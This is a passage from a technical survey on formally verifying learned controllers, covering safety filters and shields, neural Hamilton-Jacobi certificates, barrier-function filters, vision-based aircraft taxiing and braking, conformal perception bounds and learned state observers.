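The selective shield in Particle World took hours to verify because it was off for part of the input space. If a filter checks every action, its safety proof doesn't have to cover the policy. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues made this argument in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for systems with continuous states and actions. They found network verifiers ineffective for a controller that has to stay safe indefinitely, so they verified a much simpler controller and used it to guard the network.

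One of their systems is a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright. A search procedure looks for a simple formula that imitates the network, such as

u = −17.28η − 10.09ω,

where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive on every unsafe state, at most 0 on every starting state, and never increases when the simple controller takes a step. The states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant set for the simple controller. If the solver finds no suitable E, the procedure tries again with fewer starting states and covers the rest with further formulas. The pendulum needed three, each with its own set.

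While the system runs, the filter uses a model of the plant to predict where the policy's action would lead. If the predicted state is in the invariant set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the simple controller's action, which provably leads to a state in the set. This guarantee holds however the policy chooses its actions, even if it picks them at random.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the pendulum's network alone caused 60 failures. With the filter, which intervened only 65 times, there were none. Across 15 systems, the filter increased the running time by 2% to 21%. The simple controller would also be safe without the network, but in a self-driving task it took an average of 514 steps to settle, compared with 146 for the network with its filter.

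The method can handle large systems if the simple controller is easy to analyse. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verified families of linear controllers for systems with more than 800 state variables. Their analysis requires linear dynamics with bounded noise, and the guarantee holds with high probability for a fixed number of steps.

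### A learned safe set

A larger invariant set lets the filter intervene less often. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* defines the largest such set using a function V, where V(x) is the worst violation of the safety constraint along the best run from x. The set contains every state x with V(x) ≤ 0, since some sequence of actions from x then keeps the system safe forever. Computing V exactly usually requires a grid over the state space, which Zhu and colleagues considered feasible only up to about five dimensions.

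Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, replace the grid with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. They fix a backup policy, a linear controller whose output is limited to the available range. A second ReLU network, f̂, approximates how the plant moves under this backup policy. If h(x) ≤ 0 means that x satisfies the safety constraint, the verifier has to prove two conditions for every state x with V(x) ≤ 0:

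1. h(x) ≤ 0, and
2. V(f̂(x)) ≤ 0.

Let C be the set of states with V(x) ≤ 0. The first condition makes every state in C safe, and the second ensures that the backup policy keeps the system in C. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the filter accepts a proposed action u if the predicted next state f(x, u) is in C.

Using a fixed backup policy makes verification easier, because the verifier doesn't have to show that *some* safe action exists in each state. But C can then contain only states that this backup policy can keep safe. A better controller might be able to keep the system safe when it starts in other states.

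Clement and colleagues build on *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024), which trained V and verified it in a loop, and provided a benchmark of nine control tasks. Yang's pipeline searches for violations by following gradients, which can miss violations elsewhere in the state space and leave them for the slow exact verifier to find. Clement and colleagues instead use random decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to locate whole regions of violations and train V on samples from them. The trees only guide the training. A mixed-integer solver checks the final V over the entire state space, so the proof is still valid if the trees miss a region, though it can take longer.

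The table compares the two methods on four of Yang's tasks and on RoboRacer, a model car one tenth of normal size. "Coverage" is the share of safe states that C contains. A state counts as safe if the backup policy causes no violation in 100 simulated steps. All values are averages over three random initialisations.

| Task | State variables | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, trees | Time, gradient search | Time, trees |
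|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer | 4 | no certificate | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The trees also beat plain random sampling on the robot arm, producing a verified certificate in about 2,100 training rounds, while random sampling produced none in 5,000. They helped least with coverage on the cart-pole, where the violations have curved boundaries that boxes approximate poorly. There, C leaves out more than half of the safe states, so the filter will reject many harmless actions.

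### From the model to the car

The proof covers the backup policy on f̂, not on the real plant, so Clement and colleagues assume that f̂ matches the plant model f exactly on C. A ReLU network could satisfy this assumption for the robot arm and the car, because their model equations are linear and limiting a command to a range takes only two ReLUs. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which no ReLU network reproduces exactly.

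A safety margin could close this gap. Suppose f̂ is never off by more than ε anywhere in C, and V never changes by more than L times the distance between two states. If the verifier proves the stronger condition

V(f̂(x)) ≤ −Lε for every x in C,

then V is at most 0 at the next state under f as well. Clement and colleagues mention such a margin but do not carry out the proof. It would require a guaranteed ε for all of C, which a test on sampled states cannot provide. The pipeline also learns a network for h, so the first condition needs a similar margin wherever that network is inexact.

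A second gap is between f and the real system. The filter uses f to check the policy's actions, so if f is wrong, the filter can accept an action that leads out of C. The model of the car includes the car's distance from the planned path, its heading error, and the free room on each side. The model linearizes the equations for small angles and assumes that the free room stays constant. An obstacle that suddenly narrows the corridor can therefore put the car outside C, even if the filter works as designed.

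Clement and colleagues tested the filter in a more realistic simulator with sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The policy was a conventional path-following controller, not one from reinforcement learning, though the filter accepts either. Each controller drove five runs:

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Share of actions from the backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower alone | 5 of 5 | 0% |
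| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100% |
| Path follower with filter | 0 of 5 | 58% |

The second row shows that the simulation did not meet the conditions of the proof. If the car had started in C and moved as the model predicts, the backup policy alone could not have collided. The result in the third row is therefore experimental evidence, not a consequence of the theorem, and it is weak because a filter that failed in 40% of runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing five without a collision. The filtered car could also brake when it predicted a state outside C, but the verified model has no variable for speed, so the proof doesn't cover braking.

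The same certificate worked on a real miniature car, which avoided six obstacles on a track it had not driven before. In such tests, the proof still rules out errors in V as a cause of failure within the model. Other learned filters lack even this guarantee. For example, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) assesses the safety condition only through the robot's behaviour and lets its filter violate the constraint at a penalty.

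### Safe but stuck

Like the selective shield, a safety filter can leave a robot stuck short of its target. Suppose the policy steers the robot straight toward a target behind a long wall. The filter removes the part of each movement that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point closest to the target. It stops there because every further movement toward the target points straight into the wall, and the filter cancels it.

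*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) calls such a point an *undesirable equilibrium*. The filtered system stands still there, although the original controller would keep it moving. Some of these points are stable, so a small push doesn't free the system. Filters can also make runs drift away without limit. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) calculates how much extra delay or amplification a loop can tolerate while a filter with one linear constraint is active.

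Clement and colleagues' proof would still hold if the filter rejected every action and the car followed its backup policy forever. To prove that an agent also reaches its goal, a verifier has to analyse the policy and the filter together.

### Adding the filter to the network

In a very simple case, the filter is just one more ReLU. Let next x = x + u, with the requirement that x stays at most 1. If p is the policy's action, the closest permitted action is the smaller of p and 1 − x, which equals

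u = p − ReLU(p + x − 1).

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and p between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put the ReLU's output between 0 and 1, so they allow the next x to be as high as 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The true maximum is 1, because the ReLU subtracts any excess of x + p over 1. Interval bounds don't capture this dependence between the ReLU's output and x + p.

The linear relaxation from the introduction can recover this if its lower line has slope 1. Then ReLU(p + x − 1) is at least p + x − 1, so

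next x ≤ x + p − (p + x − 1) = 1.

With slope 0, the bound is again 2. The ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 1, and CROWN's usual rule picks slope 0 because the negative part of that range is longer. α-CROWN can find slope 1 by searching. The policy's action p cancels out of the proof, so the bound holds for any network. This bound calculation restates Zhu and colleagues' argument.

The proof still assumes that the model and the measured state are correct. If the real plant moves 0.05 further than the model predicts, x can reach 1.05. Lowering the filter's limit to 0.95 would fix this, and an error in the measured x requires the same kind of margin.

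### One constraint that changes with the state

In most filters, the effect of an action on safety depends on the state. A typical filter for continuous time uses a *barrier function* B, which is non-negative on the safe set. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the filter requires

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the gradient of B and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall, but only slowly near the boundary, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For a fixed state, the requirement is linear in u and has the form a(x)·u ≥ b(x). The closest permitted action to p is

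u = p + a(x) · ReLU(b(x) − a(x)·p) / ‖a(x)‖².

*Control Barrier Functionals* (2022) derives a formula of this kind from the optimality conditions of the filter's problem. The toy filter is the special case where a = −1 and b = x − 1. When a is constant, the formula contains only sums, multiplications by constants and a ReLU. When a varies, the verifier also has to bound products and a division.

Simple bounds on the filter's output can be too loose to verify its constraint. Let the action be a single number, with a between 1 and 2, b = 1 and p = 0. The filter outputs a/a², which is 1/a, so a·u is always exactly 1 and the constraint holds. Interval arithmetic bounds a/a² between 1/4 and 2, because it treats the numerator and denominator as independent. The resulting bounds on a·u are 1/4 and 4, which are too loose to verify the constraint. If a can come close to 0, the upper bound becomes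 very large. At a = 0 the action has no influence on B, and the filter has no solution if b is positive.

A better option is the *McCormick relaxation*, which encloses the product of two bounded variables between planes. For example, if a is between 1 and 2 and c is between 0 and 1, then ac lies between c and 2c. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) combines this relaxation with bound propagation to check that a trained network is a valid barrier function. Its method handles larger networks than methods based on general logic solvers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* shows how to state barrier conditions for the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier. Both papers check the barrier function behind a filter, which is a separate task from bounding the filter's output for a particular policy.

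### Several constraints

A robot near two obstacles has at least two constraints, and correcting an action for one can violate the other. The filter must then solve a *quadratic program*, which minimises the squared distance to p subject to several linear constraints. The solution generally has no single formula, because different constraints are active in different states. Most network verifiers do not accept such a program as a layer.

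For some quadratic programs, an exact encoding exists. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the solution of such a program by equations and inequalities. If the constraints are Fu ≤ Gx + g, the solution is

u = p − Fᵀλ,

where each constraint i has a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. For each i, either λᵢ is 0 or the constraint holds with equality. An on/off variable represents this choice, just as it can represent whether a ReLU is active. In the toy filter, λ is exactly ReLU(p + x − 1).

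Schwan and colleagues prove that this encoding can follow a ReLU network in the same mixed-integer program. A solver could then check the policy and its filter together, with one additional on/off variable per constraint. But the matrix F must be fixed, and only the right-hand side may change with the state. A linear plant with flat safety boundaries meets this condition. In a typical barrier filter, F depends on x, so Fu and Fᵀλ contain products of variables and the encoding does not apply. The filter's optimization problem must also have a solution in every state.

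The earlier KKT method in *Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers* (Korda and Jones, 2015) allows polynomial data, so it can include these products. In principle it can also include ReLUs, because y = ReLU(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

Another approach is to verify the solver's steps instead of the exact solution. This is useful because a controller with little computing time may have to stop its solver before it reaches the optimum. *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization* (2024) treats a fixed number of solver steps as a computation of fixed depth, like the layers of a network. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) treat gradient descent as a second dynamical system inside the physical one and compute reachable sets for both together. They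 tested this on a cart-pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor.

Ajeyemi and colleagues avoid the solver by training a feedforward network to imitate the filter's correction. They compute a reachable set for the system with this network, then enlarge the set by a bound on how far the imitation can drift from the real system. The enlarged set shows in advance whether the filtered system might get stuck, and the computation is fast enough to repeat during operation. The method is sound only if the bound on the imitation error is valid.

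Designers can also choose a filter that is easier to encode. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, a layer that enforces several linear constraints with a closed-form formula. The constraints must be independent, so they cannot outnumber the action's components. A robot that controls only its speed and steering could satisfy two. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) verifies a neural network for power plants, including two layers that correct its output. One keeps each generator within its limits, and the other matches total output to demand. This is close to verifying a policy with its filter, but it covers single decisions and does not model how each one affects the system's later states.

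### Policies that rely on their filter

If the filter is already active during training, the policy may never learn to act safely without it. To investigate this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). The experiments covered a pendulum and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, with two learning algorithms and ten random seeds per setting. Some filters switched to a backup controller, as in the work of Clement and colleagues, and others solved a quadratic program. After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

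The table shows results for agents trained with a filter that simulates a backup controller ahead of time. In half of the settings, the agent received a penalty whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
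| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D docking agents depended on the filter. When it was removed, the average return of agents trained without a penalty fell from 2.0 to −22.4. A crash subtracts only one point, so most of this drop probably came from long periods above the speed limit. Agents with the same training also varied in how much they depended on the filter, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the random seed. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not prevent it.

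The best agents overall trained without a filter and received a penalty for each safety violation. If training on real hardware requires a filter, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining it with penalties. Filters that switched to a backup controller at the last moment worked better for training than those that made small corrections early, perhaps because they let the agents explore more freely.

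Later work supports the main finding but doesn't repeat the experiment. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares policies trained with a filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, and with neither. The policy trained only with the filter performed much worse without it. The policy trained with both still reached its goal without the filter, which is consistent with the benefit of penalties in the earlier study. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the filter and its penalty made control less efficient on all three test systems. On a cart-pole, for example, the average time between control updates fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds. Because the filter and penalty were removed together, this experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from dependence on the filter.

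Other researchers want the policy to adapt to its filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy should train on the filtered system it will later run on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter in both training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training in a filtered environment does not reduce the performance that a policy can eventually reach. The theorem concerns a policy that keeps its filter, so it does not contradict Hamilton and colleagues. If the filter fails during a flight, the policy has to work alone. Without their filter, the 2D docking agents trained without penalties succeeded in only about a third of their runs.

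## Taxiing an aircraft by camera: when the state must be estimated from images

For systems that have to estimate their state from images, the usual test case in the verification literature is an aircraft that taxis down a runway by camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a simulated Cessna that rolls at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. (Sydney Katz led this work, while Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

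The state consists of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. Software converts each camera image to grey and shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels. From these 128 numbers, a neural network computes the estimates p̂ and θ̂, and a fixed formula sets the steering angle in degrees:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

In a time step Δt, the position changes by vΔt·sin θ and the heading by (v/L)Δt·tan φ, where v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line to remain on the runway, and it should also move toward the centre.

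The steering rule does not come from reinforcement learning, but a policy trained on images poses the same problem. Even a perfect steering rule can't correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the network always overestimates p by e₁ and θ by e₂. The aircraft drives straight ahead when θ and φ are both zero, so it settles at

p = −e₁ − 0.59e₂.

If the estimated heading is always 10 degrees too high, the aircraft ends up about 6 metres from the centre line.

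### Why "all possible images" is hard to define

For a controller that reads p and θ directly, the set of allowed inputs is a simple box. For a controller that uses a camera, the set would have to contain every image the camera could produce at a given position and heading, and nobody has a formula for that set. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead, which depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

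*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in the camera's angle can alter every pixel. A box containing the images from both angles would be so large that any bound on the network's output would be useless. Dividing the pixel space into cells isn't feasible either, because even two brightness levels per pixel give 2¹²⁸ cells for a 128-pixel image.

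Simple simulated scenes are an exception, because geometry determines how the image depends on the state. Estornell and colleagues verified policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. In one task, Acrobot, the policy controls a swinging arm with two links, and the joint angles determine how far each link is rotated and shifted in the image. A tool computes linear upper and lower bounds on the value of each pixel of each link, in terms of the rotation and shift. The method then layers the links over the background and passes the bounds through the policy and the equations of motion.

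The resulting sets contain every state the simulated system can reach, and they stay useful for several steps. Bounding the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds, depending on the task. But a real runway with skid marks and shadows doesn't fit the method, which requires a scene made of separate objects with known movements and was tested without changes in lighting.

### A generative network in place of the camera

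Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that draws runway images. They trained it as part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions up to 11 metres from the centre line and with heading errors of up to 30 degrees.
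2. Train a generator whose inputs are p, θ and two *latent variables* between −1 and 1. The latent variables represent anything that changes the image while p and θ stay the same, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
3. Train a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator. Most verifiers need a network of this type.
4. Connect this network's output to the input of the estimation network. The joined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can bound the steering angle over a box of states and latent variables.
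5. Divide the states into 128 × 128 cells, bound the steering angle in each cell for all latent values, and compute which cells the aircraft can enter next.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outward, probably because it has no time to turn. When it starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the line's direction, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

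These results hold for images the generator can produce. The final analysis limits the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of their original range by area. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range after their first verification results showed that the generator often produced distorted images near the edges. This is reasonable, but it could also remove realistic images that only the excluded latent values produce.

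To find what the generator misses, Katz and colleagues searched for the image it can produce that is closest to each training image. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. The search showed that an alternative generator was flawed because it produced only the stretches of runway between dashes. It also showed that the cut did little harm to the chosen generator. But two images that are close by this measure can still lead to different estimates, so the proof does not strictly cover a training image that the generator only nearly matches. The training images come from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

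### Losing less precision at each step

The analysis also includes many runs that the generator and the aircraft could not produce. It combines the extreme steering angles in a cell with the extreme headings as if the two were independent, just as the naive bounds in the docking section treated x and u in x + u. It also rounds the reachable set outward to whole cells after every step.

Cai and colleagues addressed both problems by adding the equations of motion to the joined network, which preserves the connection between heading and steering, and by chaining several steps into one large network before rounding. The final reachable set around the centre line contained 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the equations included and 240 with two chained steps. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed on this system because its first bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the tangent became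 infinite, so the team used a slower, exact method for the networks instead.

They also analysed a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the brakes 20 times per second. The state space covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

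Rounding after every step made it impossible to prove any cell safe, even those where the car is 60 metres away and barely moving. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres between decisions, but rounding can extend the computed set by a whole cell, or 60 centimetres. After enough steps, the set reaches the obstacle. Chaining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

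Slowing the controller to five decisions per second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car travels further between roundings. The slower controller was slightly worse at braking, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation.

### World models with physical inputs

The latent variables of a GAN have no clear physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't correspond to a definite range of conditions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use measurable quantities instead. A *world model* is a network that learns to generate what an agent would observe. For the braking car, theirs draws a colour image from the state and the altitude of the sun. The method works as follows:

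1. Run the policy 240 times in a driving simulator, each time with a different sun altitude between 0 and 90 degrees. Record each image with the state and the sun altitude, for a total of 13,056 images.
2. Train the world model to reproduce each image from these numbers. This takes about 30 seconds and needs no discriminator.
3. Join the world model to the distance estimator, the policy and the car's equations.
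4. Test each grid cell with 5,000 random simulations. If none ends in a collision, try to prove the cell safe by computing reachable sets forward, splitting the cell where necessary. If this fails, chain several steps together, and finally search backward from the collision states.

Inside the world model, the state determines the geometry of the image through intermediate values h. The sun altitude z then changes the brightness and contrast by replacing h with

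(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z. The product γ(z)·h is the only operation that verifiers don't routinely handle in image networks, and the McCormick relaxation from the previous section bounds it.

For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues compared only image quality. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error was 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' small generator and 0.032 for a world model of about the same size. On colour images of the braking task, the error was 0.191 for a GAN and 0.118 for a world model with less than 1% as many parameters. The second comparison favours the world model because it received the actual sun altitude of each test image, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range.

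They ran the verification on the braking task only. The first row of the table repeats the earlier result of Cai and colleagues.

| Images | Camera model | Verification method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | GAN | three chained steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey | GAN | combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | world model | combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

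The complete result in the second row uses the old GAN, so the improvement comes from the verification procedure, not the world model. The backward search alone settled 3,774 cells. The whole computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. In the third row, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. They had also replaced the benchmark's attention-based distance estimator with a convolutional network, which is much easier to verify.

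The policy fails in just over a third of the cells, where a cell counts as a failure if at least one start in it leads to a collision. Most of these collisions are unavoidable. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v, or about 57 metres from 30 m/s. Starts with less room than the car needs to stop make up almost a third of the state space.

The proofs for colour images cover every sun altitude, even if it changes from one image to the next, but not rain, fog or other traffic. All the images come from a simulator, and no theorem connects the world model to a real camera. The bounds, like those in Reluplex, use floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee against rounding errors.

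### Bounding the error instead of the image

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid modelling images altogether. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, requires only a bound on how wrong the estimates can be:

1. Combine the observation, estimator, controller and plant into one system. Its only outside inputs are the perception error e and, if necessary, a physical disturbance.
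2. Describe the estimate as x̂ = x + e, where each component of e has a fixed maximum size.
3. Choose these maximums from data. Run the estimator on test images and find bounds that contain a certain share of the errors, called the coverage.
4. Assume that an opponent chooses the worst possible error at every moment. Working backward in time on a grid of states, compute how close to the runway's edge the opponent can push the aircraft.
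5. If the opponent cannot push the aircraft off the runway from a given start, the aircraft is safe from there for every sequence of errors within the bounds.

Step 4 uses the Hamilton-Jacobi reachability of the previous section, with the perception error as the opponent's move. This is easy for taxiing because the steering command either only increases or only decreases as an error grows, so the worst error is at one end of its range. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues bound the possible commands with α,β-CROWN, which is still sound but less precise.

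They proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds, up to a coverage of 99.68%. Each computation took at most two seconds. At 99.7%, the opponent can push the aircraft off the runway, but some other choices of the two steering weights still keep it safe. This is partly because a heading error affects the settling position in proportion to the heading weight divided by the position weight. Too much weight on heading therefore lets the aircraft drift, while too much on position makes it overcorrect.

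The remaining 0.32% of errors fall outside the bounds, and the chance of encountering one grows over a run. If errors were independent and the aircraft processed one image per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one. A single such error would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't apply to those runs. However, the proof assumes the worst allowed error at every moment, which is much harsher than what a real estimator is likely to produce.

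In another test, a lunar rover's position error grows by 0.1 metres on each axis for every second that it drives without headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long the headlights can safely stay off. Random simulation missed many of the unsafe states that their analysis found, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point. In a simplified version of the task, the region that the established tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. RoVer-CoRe avoids this overestimation because it computes on a fixed grid, but the grid also restricts it to systems with few state variables.

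### Error bounds that vary with the state

A single error bound for all states must be large enough for the worst one. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate bound for each region of the state space. The researchers tested this on the mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second sets the thrust from this estimate and the true velocity. The researchers blurred the images, which made the estimates much worse at some positions than at others.

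The bounds come from *conformal prediction*. Suppose N past runs each have a score, and a new run comes from the same random process. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. With probability at least 1 − α, it is no higher than the past score with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counted from the smallest. The method applies this rule as follows:

1. Divide the positions into M regions. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and gives extra weight to early steps, because errors there have more time to grow.
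2. For each recorded run, find the largest estimation error in each region.
3. Compute a conformal bound for each region, with α/M in place of α.
4. Compute the reachable set as if the error in each region never exceeded its bound.

The probability that at least one of the M bounds fails is at most α, so the whole run stays inside the computed set with probability at least 1 − α.

With more regions, the bounds follow the local errors more closely, but each bound is stricter. For 1,500 recorded runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 75th largest error if there is a single region, and the tenth largest error in each region if there are seven.

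For the mountain car, the benefit of using several regions far outweighed the drawback. On a track 1.8 units long, the reachable set was up to 0.939 units wide with a single bound and up to 0.115 with seven regions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also tested bounds that vary with time instead of position, the best of which gave a maximum width of 0.177. Verification took longer with seven regions, 256 hours compared with about 48 for the time-based bounds, because a set that crosses a region boundary has to be split.

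Geng and colleagues also tested a model racing car that uses a laser scanner to drive around a corner. Its estimator has internal memory, but the bounds cover its errors regardless of how they arise. Using nine regions was only slightly better than using the best time-based bounds. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.46 square metres instead of 2.47, and the guaranteed distance from the walls was 21 centimetres instead of 20.

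The controller in this test always steers fully left or fully right, so the analysis has to follow both branches whenever the sign of the estimated error is uncertain. Geng and colleagues therefore merged similar branches. Allowing at most 25 branches instead of 300 cut the computing time from 213 to 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance fell from 21 to 9 centimetres.

Both studies used α = 5%, so up to one run in 20 may leave the computed set. This 5% limit is an average over random starts, so the failures could all come from one part of the starting region. RoVer-CoRe covers every start and every sequence of errors within its bounds, but it doesn't give a probability that the bounds hold for a whole run.

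The 95% figure also holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It can account for blurred images because the recorded runs included them, even though the estimator's training images did not, but it would not account for fog that appears only in later runs. The recorded runs must also use the same controller as the new ones, because a retrained policy may visit different states and encounter different errors. Waite and colleagues left two problems to future work, which are how to use data from other controllers and how to move from simulation to reality.

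### How an estimation error breaks a safety filter

The filter from the previous section, which keeps x at most 1 when next x = x + u, assumes that x is known. Suppose it uses an estimate x̂ that can be wrong by up to 0.1. The filter then ensures that x̂ + u ≤ 1, but the true next state is

next x = (x̂ + u) + (x − x̂) ≤ 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

This limit can be reached. If x is 0.9, x̂ is 0.8 and the policy proposes u = 0.5, the filter reduces the action to 0.2, which is correct for x̂ but makes the next x 1.1.

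Requiring x̂ + u ≤ 0.9 restores the original limit but allows fewer actions. The filter now keeps x at or below 0.9 when the estimate is exact, and at or below 0.8 when the estimate is 0.1 too high. The margin can also leave the filter with no action that meets the requirement. If x̂ is 1.0, u must be −0.1 or less, which is impossible for a plant that can move only 0.05 per step.

The same difficulty arises with barrier functions. *Measurement-robust* barrier functions add a margin for estimation error to the filter's constraint, but Lin and colleagues note that such a function may not exist if the error bound is too large. In a typical barrier filter, the estimate also determines the direction of the correction, so if it places an obstacle on the wrong side of a robot, the filter can push the robot toward the obstacle.

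Bounds that vary with the state could reduce the margin where estimates are accurate, but the estimate a filter receives may be in a different region from the true state. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 for x below 0.5 and at most 0.3 from 0.5 upward. If the estimate x̂ is 0.4, x could be as high as 0.7, so the filter needs a margin of 0.3 even though x̂ is in the region with the smaller bound.

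A margin based on conformal prediction protects a run only with the stated probability. Adding the filter also changes which states the system visits, so the runs used to compute the margin should include the filter.

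## Controllers with a learned state observer

The proofs for camera-based estimates either modelled the images or assumed a limit on the estimation error. With an *observer*, which is an estimator with memory, a proof can instead show that the error shrinks to zero. At each time step, the observer uses a model of the plant to predict the next state from its current estimate. It then corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual sensor reading and the reading its estimate implies.

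Suppose a drone climbs 1 metre per step and measures its height but not its speed. An observer needs at least two height readings and a model of the motion to infer the speed. The drone starts at height 0 with speed 1, but the observer initially estimates 0 for both. At each step, the observer predicts the next state, then adds twice the difference between the measured and estimated heights to the predicted height, and the difference itself to the predicted speed. In the first step, the sensor reads 0 as expected, so the estimate stays the same while the drone climbs to 1. In the second step, the sensor reads 1 instead of 0. The prediction is still 0 for both, and the correction changes it to height 2 and speed 1, which is exactly the drone's next state.

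Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced the fixed correction with a neural network φ. (Lujie Yang led this work, which is separate from the Aurora study by Yang, Zheng and Chen.) If the plant moves by next x = f(x, u) and the sensors read y = h(x), the observer computes

next x̂ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

The last term cancels the correction when the reading matches the estimate, so an exact estimate stays exact. A second network, the controller, computes the action u from x̂ and y.

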